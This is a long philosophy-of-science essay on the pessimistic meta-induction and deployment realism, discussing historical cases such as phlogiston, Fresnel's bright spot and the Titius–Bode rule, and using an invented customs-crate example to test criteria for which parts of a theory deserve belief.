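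Joseph Priestley tried this in the early 1780s. He placed minium, a red calx of lead, in a glass vessel of inflammable air (hydrogen) standing over water, and heated it with a burning lens. The minium turned black and then ran together as liquid lead, while the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. The calx appeared to have absorbed phlogiston, as the theory required, but the hydrogen had in fact removed oxygen from the calx and combined with it to form water. For a simple lead calx the reaction is PbO + H₂ → Pb + H₂O. Because Priestley had trapped the gas over water, he could not easily have noticed the water that the reaction produced.

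One reason to call this prediction novel is that Stahl died in 1734, long before Cavendish described the gas, so the result can't have played any part in building the original theory. A sceptic could reply that the original theory did not predict it either. The prediction depends on the further assumption that inflammable air is phlogiston, which chemists adopted because metals give off the gas in acid. They had seen the gas come out of metals and predicted that putting it back would make metal, which is close to predicting the reverse of a known change.

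One could also argue that the prediction did not concern a new type of phenomenon. Smelters had been turning calxes into metal with charcoal for thousands of years, and Priestley merely used a different source of phlogiston. On this view, the prediction resembles an astronomer's forecast of where Mars will be next year.

These objections show that the prediction was less daring than Poisson's, and a realist could fairly give it less weight than the bright spot. But it still seems novel enough to pass the test. Chemists had a separate reason for identifying inflammable air with phlogiston, and did not adopt the assumption to fit Priestley's result. Without the theory, nothing about smelting suggests that a gas from dissolving iron could replace charcoal.

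The phlogiston theory also had well-known failures. Metals gain weight when they turn into a calx, although according to the theory they lose phlogiston, and the calx of mercury turns back into metal when heated with no obvious source of phlogiston. Chemists found ways round both problems, but these made the theory somewhat less simple. The failures are good reasons for thinking the theory false, which everyone in the debate already accepts, but they don't explain why it was right about inflammable air.

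Modern chemistry suggests why phlogiston theory succeeded. If we read "gains phlogiston" as "loses oxygen", much of what Stahl's followers believed about burning and smelting is correct. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that the theory described, to some extent, the real causal or lawlike structure of the world. Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, replies that this account depends on the truth of the current theory of oxidation and reduction, which explains the success better on its own. Neither dismisses phlogiston chemistry as an immature science with no success to explain.

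### Two later lists

Laudan chose theories whose central terms, in his view, refer to nothing, and paid less attention to how they had succeeded. Lyons in 2002 and Vickers in 2013 looked for theories that had made successful novel predictions and that we now think false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both lists, which have seven entries in common:

- the caloric theory of heat;
- the phlogiston theory;
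- Fresnel's wave theory and the optical ether;
- William Rankine's theory that heat is the motion of tiny vortices;
- August Kekulé's model of the benzene molecule;
- Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which in Vickers's entry predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium;
- Paul Dirac's relativistic theory of the electron, which led to the prediction of the positron.

Lyons also lists Newtonian mechanics, Pierre de Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path, Maxwell's ether theory, John Dalton's atomic theory, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic law and the original big bang theory. Vickers left these six out because he thought them less significant for the debate. Omitting Newtonian mechanics is understandable, since most realists would be happy to have it on the list.

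Vickers's other thirteen entries are:

- Meckel's vital force and the gill slits;
- August Weismann's theory of inheritance, which implied that sex cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material;
- the Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets;
- Johannes Kepler's predictions about the rotation of the Sun;
- Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction;
- Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction of the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum;
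- Velikovsky's prediction that Venus is hot;
- steady state cosmology, on which the universe has always looked much the same;
- the achromatic telescope, which eighteenth-century lens makers modelled on a mistaken theory of the eye;
- Hermann Minkowski's theory of the momentum of light;
- S-matrix theory, a theory of the 1960s on which no particle is elementary;
- Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory of the electron, which implied that its mass varies with speed;
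- the assumption in statistical mechanics that a substance contains infinitely many particles, which physicists use to explain changes such as boiling.

About twenty of the twenty-six theories on the combined list have no counterpart on Laudan's. Laudan's theories all predate the twentieth century, but eight of Vickers's twenty come from it, most of them in physics. A realist can't call the atomic physics of 1913 an immature science without casting doubt on much that physicists still believe.

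Another difference is that many of the central terms on the new lists do refer. Atoms, benzene molecules, sex cells and the Sun all exist. Kepler held that a force from the rotating Sun sweeps the planets round their orbits. From this he inferred, correctly, that the Sun turns in the same direction as the planets and faster than any of them goes round it. Laudan's premise about reference doesn't help the critic in these cases. The critic has to show instead that what the theories said about these things was too far from the truth. That is easy for Kepler's force, which pushes planets sideways, but harder for Kekulé's benzene ring.

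Vickers claims only that realists have to respond to every entry, not that every entry refutes realism, and he dismisses some of them himself. The lens makers, for example, thought that the eye avoids coloured fringes by combining materials that bend light differently. This was false, but it encouraged them to try lenses made of two kinds of glass, which worked. The belief implied only that some combination of glasses would work, which Vickers thinks is too vague to be impressive. The design of an actual lens depended on how the two glasses bend light.

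### Can a novel success be luck?

The Titius–Bode rule is a good test of how much one successful prediction can establish. Johann Titius published it in the 1760s, and Johann Bode made it famous. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 10 units, the distances of the other planets are

r = 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 4 units, which requires setting n to minus infinity. The rule fitted the six known planets quite well, as it should have, since Titius had designed it to fit them. It left a gap at n = 3 and implied a distance for any planet beyond Saturn. Over the next eighty years astronomers discovered bodies in both places, and then one more.

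| Body | Year of discovery | n | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 196 | 192 | 2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 28 | 27.7 | 1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 388 | 301 | 29% |

By 1801 Titius's rule had made two numerical predictions that were novel by any definition and accurate to within about 2%. Yet it described no cause that would put planets at these distances, and its next prediction failed badly. John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction has no special value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains his view that hypotheses proposed before the evidence are stronger because they usually have some other ground in what we already know. On this view, a mere guess gains nothing from coming before the evidence. That fits Titius's rule well, although a realist can accept this verdict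 on the rule without accepting Keynes's general view.

The success may not have been entirely luck. Planets that are too close together disturb one another's orbits, so a stable system tends to have wider gaps farther out, and any rule with steadily growing distances will partly fit that pattern. But this does not explain why the errors were as small as 1% or 2%.

Requiring several successes makes luck a less likely explanation but may not rule it out. Suppose a planet beyond Saturn was equally likely to lie anywhere between 120 and 300 units from the Sun, and a body in the gap anywhere between 20 and 45. The chance of the planet lying within 5 units of the rule's figure was then 10 in 180, or about 1 in 18, and the chance of the body lying within half a unit of 28 was 1 in 25. If the two were independent, the chance of both was 1 in 450. But if people had proposed a few hundred such rules,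 we should expect about one of them to do as well by luck, and we would remember that one.

Requiring a third success would have excluded the Titius-Bode rule, but only after Neptune was found away from where the rule placed it. A realist in 1801 could not have known that two successes were too few. More importantly, the requirement would not remove the strongest cases, the ether theories of Fresnel and Maxwell. In 1832 William Rowan Hamilton derived from Fresnel's theory that a ray entering certain crystals in a particular direction should spread into a hollow cone, and Humphrey Lloyd soon observed it. Maxwell's theory also had several novel successes. Demanding more successes would probably remove the phlogiston theory before either ether theory.

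Requiring precision similarly excludes Velikovsky's hot Venus and weakens Kepler's case, since Kepler guessed that the Sun turns once in about three days and the true figure is about 25 days. It also helps the realist with a case that Lyons takes from 1801, when Johann Georg von Soldner treated light as particles with weight and inferred that starlight should bend as it passes a massive body. Soldner calculated a bend of 0.84 seconds of arc for light grazing the Sun, but observers of the 1919 eclipse found roughly twice that, as general relativity predicts. A realist can therefore avoid counting Soldner's prediction as a success by requiring the right amount of bending rather than only a new type of phenomenon.

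However, some false theories have made very precise predictions, including Sommerfeld's and Kirchhoff's. Lyons also cites the discovery of Neptune, which Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each predicted from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Johann Galle found the planet within a degree of Le Verrier's position. But Le Verrier had overestimated its average distance from the Sun by six times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Adams by seven. Their estimates of its mass were about two and three times the actual value, respectively. These errors arose partly because both had started from the distance given by Titius's rule. A realist can answer that the prediction depended mainly on Newton's law of gravity, and that the errors partly offset each other because a heavier planet farther away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one would. This seems right, but it defends only part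 of what the astronomers assumed, which is the strategy of selective realism and doesn't depend on whether the science was immature.

Kyle Stanford objects that realists have no principled way to say how impressive a success must be before we ought to believe the theory. Vickers replies that they don't need a threshold. He grades predictions by how easily they could have come true by luck and by how closely they match experiment, and proposes that confidence should rise with both. This is a sensible view of evidence, and it allows a realist to dismiss Velikovsky without setting an exact threshold. It also makes realism harder to refute, because a false theory with a modest success is no longer a clear counterexample. But the bright spot scores highly on both measures, so on Vickers's scale someone in 1819 should have had considerable confidence in whatever produced the prediction.

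### How far the reply gets

The appeal to immaturity works best against the plain induction from past falsity to present falsity. It removes five of Laudan's twelve theories fairly clearly, and perhaps three more, which leaves no reason to trust his six-to-one ratio. The later lists replace many of the lost cases, but they are also collections of problem cases. Nobody has compared them with a full count of the true theories that made novel predictions.

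Excluding immature theories is much less effective against the argument that each successful but false theory is a counterexample to realism, because Fresnel's theory of light remains. Even a realist who tolerates some exceptions, as Park does, has to explain how a false theory could predict light at the centre of a shadow.

Removing the immature cases also leaves theories that are harder for realists to set aside. Laudan's original list included medieval astronomy and ancient medicine, which realists could easily say were nothing like modern science. The remaining theories resemble present ones far more closely. They come mostly from mathematical physics and chemistry, and their supporters tested them by careful experiment. A realist who wants to set them aside as well needs some further difference between the science of Fresnel's or Bohr's time and our own.

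## Is present science different enough from past science to escape the induction?

Some realists argue that past science as a whole, mature or not, is a poor guide to present science. Michael Devitt argues that scientists are now much better at finding out about unobservables. He compares the posited unobservables that definitely exist with those that don't or whose status is unclear, and thinks the ratio has improved over time. He may be right, but he has to use present theories to decide which old posits exist, and the pessimist doubts those theories. Other realists have looked for a difference that both sides can measure.

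### The growth of scientific work

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, measures scientific work by the number of journal articles and the number of scientists. Both have doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. If the doubling time has always been 20 years, the total amount of work ever done also doubles every 20 years. Twenty years ago the total was half of what it is now, forty years ago a quarter, sixty years ago an eighth and eighty years ago a sixteenth. So 15/16 of all scientific work, or about 94%, dates from the last 80 years. In general, the share done in the last n doubling times is

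1 − 1/2ⁿ

With a doubling time of 15 years, the share for the last 80 years is 97.5%.

Fahrbach also estimates that scientists had published about 3 million articles by 1915, 20 to 25 million by 1970 and 60 to 80 million by 2010. The total roughly tripled between 1970 and 2010, which implies a doubling time of about 25 years, somewhat longer than the one he uses. Even at that rate, 89% of all scientific work was done in the last 80 years.

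Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done at most 5% of all scientific work to date. The theories of light, which philosophers often cite as a series of revolutions, last changed before the 1930s. These changes look fairly regular when plotted by year, which leads us to expect another, but when plotted by amount of scientific work they cluster near the beginning, followed by a long stable period.

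Fahrbach prefers to separate present from past science by the amount of scientific work done, because more work generally gives a theory more chances to fail. Chemists use the periodic table to analyse reactions, any of which could have revealed matter not made of the known elements. He lists theories that have passed such tests without serious trouble for the last 50 to 80 years, including evolution, the periodic table, the conservation of mass-energy and the germ theory of disease. He doubts that an anti-realist could find more than one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted and then abandoned in that period.

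Geologists' belief in fixed continents, which they gave up in the 1960s, is one possible counterexample. Fahrbach could reply that it was never as successful as the theories on his list. He says much the same about medicine, where later research contradicted 16% of 49 highly cited clinical studies and found weaker effects in another 16%. He says a single study is not enough to make a claim one of our most successful theories. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on how we pick out the most successful theories, and he admits that he has no precise account of degrees of success.

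His list also leaves out fundamental physics. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach explains that some theories in that field are extremely successful but may not be approximately true. Physicists can treat gravity as a force, a field or a feature of space-time, and the choice may make no observable difference. He also cites the conflict between quantum theory and relativity. The exception is honest, but it weakens his reply because the hardest cases for realists, from Fresnel's ether to Bohr's atom, come from the fundamental physics of their day.

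### Counting theories

Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked list with a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 instances of "theory" from various sources and drew 40 of them at random. Scientists still accepted 29 of the 40, had abandoned six and were debating five. Mizrahi concluded that these figures support an optimistic induction better than a pessimistic one. He also drew a sample of 40 laws, and Norton (2026) reports in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* that scientists had abandoned 12.5% of them. Mizrahi later searched the JSTOR and Springer databases and again found no sign that the history of science is a graveyard of theories.

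Random sampling prevents Mizrahi from choosing the cases that suit him, but it can't correct a bias in the collection he drew from. Writers have more reason to mention a theory that is still in use than one that scientists have forgotten. Counting everything called a "theory" also gives a narrow hypothesis the same weight as general relativity. And the pessimist's claim is about successful theories, so a sample that isn't restricted to them is drawn from the wrong population.

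A further problem is that recent theories have had little time to fail. Most people in a random sample of everyone born since 1900 would be alive, but that would not show that most people never die. To estimate how long theories last, we would need to take the successful theories of a given date, say 1850, and count those that scientists still accept. Park's argument from the growth of science has the same weakness. He says that most successful theories date from the twentieth century and that most of their central terms refer, judged by current theories. This result is unsurprising because many of the theories he is judging are themselves current.

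### Success as a test for truth

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that even a long list of successful false theories would not show that success is a bad test for truth. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory is successful, and that 5% of false theories are successful too. Writing T for "the theory is true" and S for "the theory is successful", Bayes' rule gives

P(T|S) = P(S|T)P(T) / [P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)P(not-T)]

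= (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.02 / 0.069 ≈ 0.29

So about seven in ten successful theories are false, even though success raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. Anyone who concludes from this that success is a poor test of truth, overlooking how rare true theories were to begin with, commits the base-rate fallacy.

Even Laudan's guess of six successful false theories for each successful true one is compatible with a test this good. If about 1 theory in 121 were true, 5% of the 120 false ones would pass the test, which is six.

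This is a good reply to anyone who infers that success is a poor test merely because most successful past theories were false. But it doesn't show that today's successful theories are probably true, which would require the base rate to have risen. With the same test, a successful theory is more likely true than false only if more than 1 theory in 21 is true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender pointed out in 2004 that the no-miracles argument has the same gap. Realists who say that a false theory would very rarely succeed have given a reason to think P(S|not-T) is small, but they also need the base rate to conclude that a successful theory is probably true.

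The 5% figure is also only an assumption. To estimate it from history, we would have to know how many false theories were unsuccessful, and historians have little reason to keep track of those. So Lewis shows only that the list is compatible with success being a good test.

### Running the argument in 1890

Brad Wray objects that scientists could have used Fahrbach's argument at earlier dates and been wrong. In 1950 they could have dismissed the failed theories from before 1890 as an unrepresentative sample and trusted the more recent ones. In 1890 they could have said the same about the theories of the previous sixty years. The arithmetic supports him, because if the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the last sixty years contain seven-eighths of all the work done so far, whatever the date. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), Wray argues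 that Fahrbach and Devitt tacitly claim a privileged position for the present.

The objection is strongest for 1890. By then physicists had accepted the wave theory of light for about sixty years, while the theory of evolution and the periodic table were only two or three decades old. Anyone looking for a theory that had stayed stable while scientific work multiplied would probably have chosen the wave theory, including the ether. In 1884 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Philadelphia that the reality of the ether was one thing physicists could be sure of.

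The objection is weaker for 1950. Relativity and quantum mechanics had recently overturned physics, so nobody could have said that its best theories had been stable since 1890. Someone who left out fundamental physics, as Fahrbach does, and listed evolution, the periodic table and the germ theory would have correctly predicted that they would last. Wray's rerun is therefore a good reason to distrust the growth argument in physics, but a much weaker reason to distrust it in chemistry and biology.

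Psillos replies that Wray's argument assumes science is equally far from the truth at all times. If later theories are closer to the truth, scientists today have more right to expect stability than scientists in 1890 had. Psillos says Wray's reasoning implies that general relativity is as likely to be overthrown as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, which he finds odd given the evidence for general relativity. But a pessimist will ask how we know that general relativity is closer to the truth about gravity, rather than just better at predicting its effects. The example is also awkward because general relativity belongs to the field that Fahrbach exempts.

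Park replies that the pessimist's reasoning leads to a paradox. Each time scientists discard a theory, the pessimist has one more reason to expect them to discard the next. Yet newer theories are more successful than older ones, which is a reason to think they are more likely to be close to the truth. So a newer theory seems both more likely to be close to the truth and more likely to be abandoned. This is less paradoxical than it looks. Newton's mechanics was much closer to the truth than the theory of vortices it replaced, but physicists eventually replaced it too. A pessimist can also deny that more successful theories are likely to be closer to the truth, which is the point in dispute.

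Realists do not have to claim that present theories are final. In a blog post, *the persistence of realism* (2020), Magnus complains that much of the debate treats realism as committed to "finalism", the view that scientists will never need to revise their present answers. Fahrbach comes close to finalism, because he predicts by optimistic induction that our best theories will pass every future test. A realist who claims only approximate truth can expect some failures, so Wray's argument is less of a threat to that position.

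Florian Müller doubts that the amount of work is a good measure of progress. He expects diminishing returns, since establishing the basic results of a science usually takes much less time than advancing it later. Physics World has reported on a study which found that knowledge has grown only linearly while the number of publications has grown exponentially, although a physicist outside the study thought the result needed further analysis. Whether progress is linear or exponential matters to Fahrbach's argument because, if science had advanced at a constant rate since 1700, the last 80 years would account for only about a quarter of the progress.

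Fahrbach argues against projecting the past rate of theory change per article onto present science. Theories of light changed at least four times while scientists were publishing their first 3 million articles, or more than once per million. He says that scientists now publish over 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate we should expect a revolution every other month. His own totals suggest two or three million a year, but two or three revolutions a year would be nearly as absurd. We don't see these revolutions, which is what we would expect if present theories were true. But we would also expect this if Müller were right that each new article tests established theories less than the early ones did.

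### Better evidence

A more promising argument is that the evidence has improved. Doppelt restricts realism to the best current theories. He thinks they are better confirmed than any earlier theory could have been, because earlier scientists knew of fewer kinds of phenomena. A pessimist can answer that the best theories of the past also met higher standards than their predecessors, and that future theories will meet higher standards still. Doppelt replies that standards of success change more slowly than theories, so we should not expect the standards to change soon. That may be true, but slow change would be enough for the pessimist, who does not have to say when present theories will fail.

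In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach supplies some of what Doppelt's argument lacks. He argues that evidence in many fields has grown enormously in amount, variety and precision since about the Second World War, where before he relied on the volume of research alone. In 2005, for example, two teams tested E = mc² by taking independent measurements and exchanging the results simultaneously, and found that the equation held to better than one part in a million.

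He also explains why more evidence does not always produce better theories. Economists have collected huge amounts of data without finding very successful theories for large parts of their subject. Psychologists have run many experiments, but the results bear on many small theories, none of which gains much support. In other fields, scientists may lack the computing power to work out what a theory predicts. Scientists also rarely set out to test a theory they already accept. They mostly test it while using it for something else, when they would notice if it failed.

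Fahrbach thinks some theories have overcome all these obstacles and are now very successful, whereas almost every refuted theory was at best moderately successful. If so, the past failures give us little reason to expect today's best theories to fail. To test this, he suggests comparing textbooks from recent decades. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield compared seven astronomy textbooks published over four decades and found that they largely agreed about how the universe expanded and cooled.

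This is a better answer to Wray than the growth of science alone, because it relies on a difference in evidence that a scientist in 1890 could not have claimed. But Fahrbach himself discusses another objection. If evidence keeps growing, scientists in 2100 may see only a small difference between our evidence and Fresnel's, and may think the great leap happened in their own century. He replies that whether we can project past failures onto present theories must have an objective answer, which cannot depend on when somebody asks. He also imagines the science of 2200, with hundreds of new kinds of instrument, and says that nobody would project the failures of our past onto theories with that much support.

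I think most readers would grant Fahrbach both points, but they don't establish that today's evidence has already reached the threshold. He also argues that refutations stopped once theories became more than moderately successful. That is the right sort of evidence, but it comes from a few decades and depends on judgements of success that he makes without examining the old theories one by one.

### Norton's diagnosis

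Norton thinks the pessimistic meta-induction fails by every standard we could use to judge an induction. He accepts Mizrahi's complaint that the sample is biased, and also doubts that counting theories is the right method. He thinks an induction is good only if facts about its subject matter license it. For example, we can generalise from one sample of a chemical element to others because we know that samples of an element are alike in many respects. Elay Shech looked for facts that would license an induction from past theories to present ones, but found too little uniformity in scientists' methods, their circumstances or the kinds of explanation they gave. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, similarly argues that the pessimist has to show why our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own.

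Shech's result seems to me a serious problem for pessimists who argue from a simple proportion of failed theories. It is also a problem for optimists who argue the same way from theories that survived. If the history of science is too varied to support the conclusion that most present theories are false, Mizrahi's 29 accepted theories can't do much to show that most are true.

Norton's most important objection, which he takes from Psillos, is that the pessimist ignores the evidence for present theories. Chemists have abundant evidence that burning is combination with oxygen, and it would be absurd for them to give this up because the phlogiston theory failed. Past failures are at most a reason for caution in judging the evidence. This is a strong objection to anyone who treats a theory's place in history as more important than the experiments that support it. It is less effective against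 the reductio form of Laudan's argument, which concerns how far experimental success can support claims about unobservables. To answer that, the realist has to show why the evidence for oxygen is better than the evidence for the ether was, not just that there is a lot of it.

Norton also finds the induction self-defeating. If we can't trust inductions in our best science, he says, we should trust an induction about the history of science even less. But an anti-realist can trust inductions about observable events, such as scientists giving up theories, and still doubt inferences to unobservables. And if the induction is meant as a reductio, the critic can use the realist's standards without accepting them.

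### The successes of the past

Even if Doppelt and Fahrbach are right that our best theories have far better evidence than any past theory, the novel successes of past theories still need explaining. Doppelt wants current theories to explain them, but Mario Alai objects that current theories can do so only by showing what the discarded theories got right, so Doppelt would have to admit that those theories were partly true.

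The bright spot supports Alai. According to modern physics, Fresnel's prediction succeeded because light from different parts of a wavefront adds up and cancels much as he calculated. If he had been wrong about that as well as about the ether, his success would still be unexplained. Fahrbach can call the wave theory's overall success moderate by modern standards, but that does not explain the bright spot. So even a realist who is confident about present science needs to say which of Fresnel's claims were responsible for the prediction.

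## How does deployment realism choose which parts of a theory to believe?

Deployment realists believe the claims that scientists needed to derive a theory's successful predictions, and suspend judgement about the rest. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1993) and Psillos (1994) developed the view independently, and Lyons (2006) named it in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*. Deployment realism applies the no-miracles argument to individual claims. A prediction's success would be a miracle if the claims used to derive it were badly wrong, but not if the theory also contained false claims that contributed nothing to the prediction.

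The method has five steps:

1. Choose a successful novel prediction.
2. Reconstruct its derivation, including any assumptions from outside the theory.
3. Identify the claims that did the work.
4. Believe those claims, at least as approximations.
5. Check whether later theories kept them.

The last step is to check the realist's choice against later theories. If a later theory contradicts a claim that the earlier theory needed for its success, the critic has a counterexample. A claim that later theories keep may still be false, because scientists can carry a mistake from one theory to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Psillos's further argument that truth best explains why successive theories converge on the same claims and continue to succeed with them.

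Most of the difficulty is in the third step, as an invented example shows. A customs inspector finds a watertight crate on a quay. The label gives the weight of the contents as 60 kg, and she believes that the gang who own it ship only lead. She knows that an empty crate of this kind weighs 10 kg and takes up 50 litres. She reasons as follows:

- The crate holds 60 kg of lead.
- The crate and its contents therefore weigh 70 kg.
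- A body under water seems lighter by 1 kg for each litre of water it displaces, so the crate will seem 50 kg lighter.
- If it hangs under water from a spring balance, the balance will read 20 kg.

The balance does read 20 kg. She then opens the crate and finds 60 kg of iron. Her prediction was exact, but she derived it from a false claim. Did its success give her any reason to believe in the lead?

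### Kitcher's working posits

Kitcher distinguished working posits, which figure in a theory's explanations, from presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if those explanations are true. The usual example of a presuppositional posit is the ether. Fresnel's explanations were about waves, and he assumed a medium because he thought waves needed one. Egg, in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, quotes Kitcher's view that Fresnel could have made the same predictions without the ether. Kitcher also called such posits "idle wheels", a stronger description, since a presuppositional posit may seem indispensable to everyone who uses the theory.

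The lead looks presuppositional, because the inspector's arithmetic uses only a weight, and she supposes that lead is what has that weight. But she could fairly answer that she used the lead, since her derivation began with it. Kitcher's distinction doesn't settle how to treat a single claim when the derivation needs only part of it.

Egg would believe in a posit used in a successful theory only once scientists had found it causing events that would not otherwise have happened. His example is the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to disappear in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. Enrico Fermi then built a successful theory of beta decay on it, and by 1950 physicists generally accepted the particle without direct evidence. Egg compares the neutrino's status at that time to the ether's at the end of the nineteenth century. The neutrino met his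 test later in the 1950s, when Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the products of neutrinos striking protons.

This standard would have kept physicists from believing in the ether, but also from believing in the neutrino for some twenty years after Fermi's theory. It may also leave little to believe. Egg concedes that his realist might be able to say only that a neutrino is something produced by beta decay that can cause the reverse process. Most deployment realists also believe in posits that contribute to successful predictions, so they need a test for which posits do.

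### Psillos's criterion

Psillos proposed a test in 1999. Let H be the hypothesis in question, H′ the other hypotheses of the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions and P the prediction. H contributes indispensably to P if three conditions hold:

1. H, H′ and A together entail P.
2. H′ and A alone do not entail P.
3. No other available hypothesis H* that is consistent with H′ and A can replace H in the derivation.

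Psillos added that the replacement must be independently motivated and potentially explanatory, and must not be ad hoc, which rules out building P into it. Without these limits every hypothesis would fail the third condition, since a method devised by the logician William Craig can replace a formalised theory with another that has the same observable consequences and mentions nothing unobservable.

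The hypothesis that the crate contains lead meets the first two conditions, since the inspector can't work out the reading without some claim about the contents. It meets the third if nobody has another idea about the crate, in which case it is indispensable and she should believe it. But if a colleague has seen the gang's order for 60 kg of iron, the iron hypothesis is a suitable replacement and the lead hypothesis is dispensable. Although the iron hypothesis is true, it is dispensable too by the same reasoning, because the lead hypothesis could replace it.

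### Lyons's objections

Lyons objects that the third condition is too vague to apply. Psillos doesn't say whether a replacement must be available when the scientist proposes the theory, when she derives the prediction, when somebody confirms it or at any time afterwards. He also doesn't say whether the replacement may sacrifice the theory's other successes, or whether it must be consistent with auxiliary assumptions that are themselves idle. Lyons adds that Psillos never applies the criterion in his own case studies. Alai (2021) replies in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* that Psillos does rely on the idea behind it, for example in arguing that Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound "did not depend on" caloric. This is a fair defence of Psillos's intentions, but it doesn't make the third condition clearer.

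Lyons also thinks the condition is irrelevant. The order for iron has no bearing on how the inspector reached her answer. The absence of a rival also doesn't show that a hypothesis was indispensable, because scientists seldom look for replacements for hypotheses that work well. Lyons later added that most respectable rivals in the history of science either contradicted the surrounding assumptions or were ad hoc in Psillos's sense. If so, the third condition hardly ever excludes anything.

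Lyons proposes dropping the condition and giving credit to every claim that actually led scientists to the prediction, including mystical beliefs, weak analogies and mistakes in calculation. By this standard, the inspector's success counts in favour of the lead and of her belief that the gang ship nothing else. Both are false, so the crate is a counterexample to deployment realism. Lyons finds real examples of such counterexamples in the work of Kepler and in the discovery of Neptune.

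This standard seems far too generous. Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, points out that scientists nearly always try some ideas that fail before they succeed. A rejected idea may have helped to cause a scientist's success, but nobody would say that the success supports it. Alai appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. To explain why the inspector got the reading right, we need only suppose that she was right about the weight.

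Lyons is right that the presence or absence of rivals doesn't settle whether a scientist used a hypothesis. But a realist also has to ask which of the claims the scientist used had to be roughly correct for her success not to be a coincidence.

### A weaker claim that would do

Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, offers a more direct test. A theory's success gives no reason to believe a hypothesis if the hypothesis contributed to a step in deriving that success only by entailing a weaker claim, and the weaker claim, together with the other assumptions, is enough for the same step.

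The inspector used the claim "The crate holds 60 kg of lead" in her calculation, but she needed only what it entails, that the contents weigh 60 kg. So the claim that the contents are lead earns no belief, whether or not her colleagues have thought of an alternative. Under Lyons's standard it would earn belief because she used it, and under Psillos's it would earn belief only if nobody had a suitable rival.

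Vickers's main historical example is Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium. Bohr assumed that electrons travel round the nucleus on permitted orbits, each with a definite energy. There are no such orbits, but his derivation needs only the claim that an electron in an atom can have certain energies and no others, which physicists still accept.

Alai uses the idea to replace Psillos's third condition. H is essential to P only if no proper part of H, together with H′ and A, would yield P. A weaker part counts even if no one has thought of it, so it no longer matters when it became available. A hypothesis can also be essential to one prediction and not to another. The figure of 60 kg is essential to predicting the balance reading, because the weaker claim that the contents weigh between 50 and 70 kg would predict only a reading between 10 and 30 kg. It isn't essential to predicting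 that the crate will sink, because any weight above 40 kg would sink it.

Alai holds that a hypothesis essential to a risky novel prediction must be completely true, because any false part would be unnecessary to the derivation. He draws the testable consequence that two incompatible hypotheses have never both been essential to the same risky novel prediction. But he also says we can never be certain that a hypothesis is essential, because a weaker part of it, which nobody has noticed, may be enough to derive the prediction. If a critic produced two incompatible hypotheses that both seemed essential, Alai could reply that at least one of them must have such a part, which makes his claim harder to refute than it first appears.

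The test also has to exclude artificially weakened claims. For example, "the contents weigh 60 kg" entails "either the contents weigh 60 kg or a diver will pull on the balance until it reads 20 kg". The second claim is weaker, but with the inspector's other assumptions it still yields the right reading. If we allowed replacements like this, no hypothesis would be essential.

Vickers replies that a diver played no part in the derivation, so the claim about the weight didn't contribute to it in virtue of entailing anything about one. This is plausible, though he admits that a full account of "in virtue of" would involve difficult metaphysics.

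Alai uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's definition, which requires a part of a claim to keep to the claim's subject matter. Whatever would make the part true must follow from something that would make the whole true, and whatever would make the part false must follow from something that would make the whole false. The "either … or" claim fails this test because a diver's pulling on the balance would make it true, but doesn't follow from anything that makes the contents weigh 60 kg.

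Yablo's definition is more exact, but it requires us to describe what makes a claim true no more specifically than the claim requires. Suppose we count "the contents weigh 45 kg" as one of the things that would make "the contents weigh more than 40 kg" true. The contents weighing 45 kg doesn't follow from their weighing 60 kg, so "more than 40 kg" would not be a part of "60 kg", though it surely should be.

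Vickers mentions another problem but leaves it open: we can sometimes weaken either of two assumptions, but not both. For example, we might predict that a crate will sink because it weighs 10 kg empty, its contents weigh 60 kg, and it sinks if the total is over 50 kg. If the empty crate weighs 10 kg, the contents need only weigh more than 40 kg, so the prediction's success gives us no reason to believe the figure of 60. If the contents weigh 60 kg, the crate will sink whatever it weighs empty, so we have no reason to believe the figure of 10 either. But if we weaken both assumptions, the contents could weigh 41 kg and the empty crate 1 kg, and the crate would float.

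One possible solution is to say that the success supports only the joint claim that the crate and its contents together weigh more than 50 kg. But if we may replace several premises with what they jointly entail, we can repeat this until only the prediction is left. According to Peters, Vickers had blocked this in an earlier paper by requiring us to keep every step at which several claims combine. The requirement keeps the test from becoming trivial, but it also rules out the joint claim as a solution.

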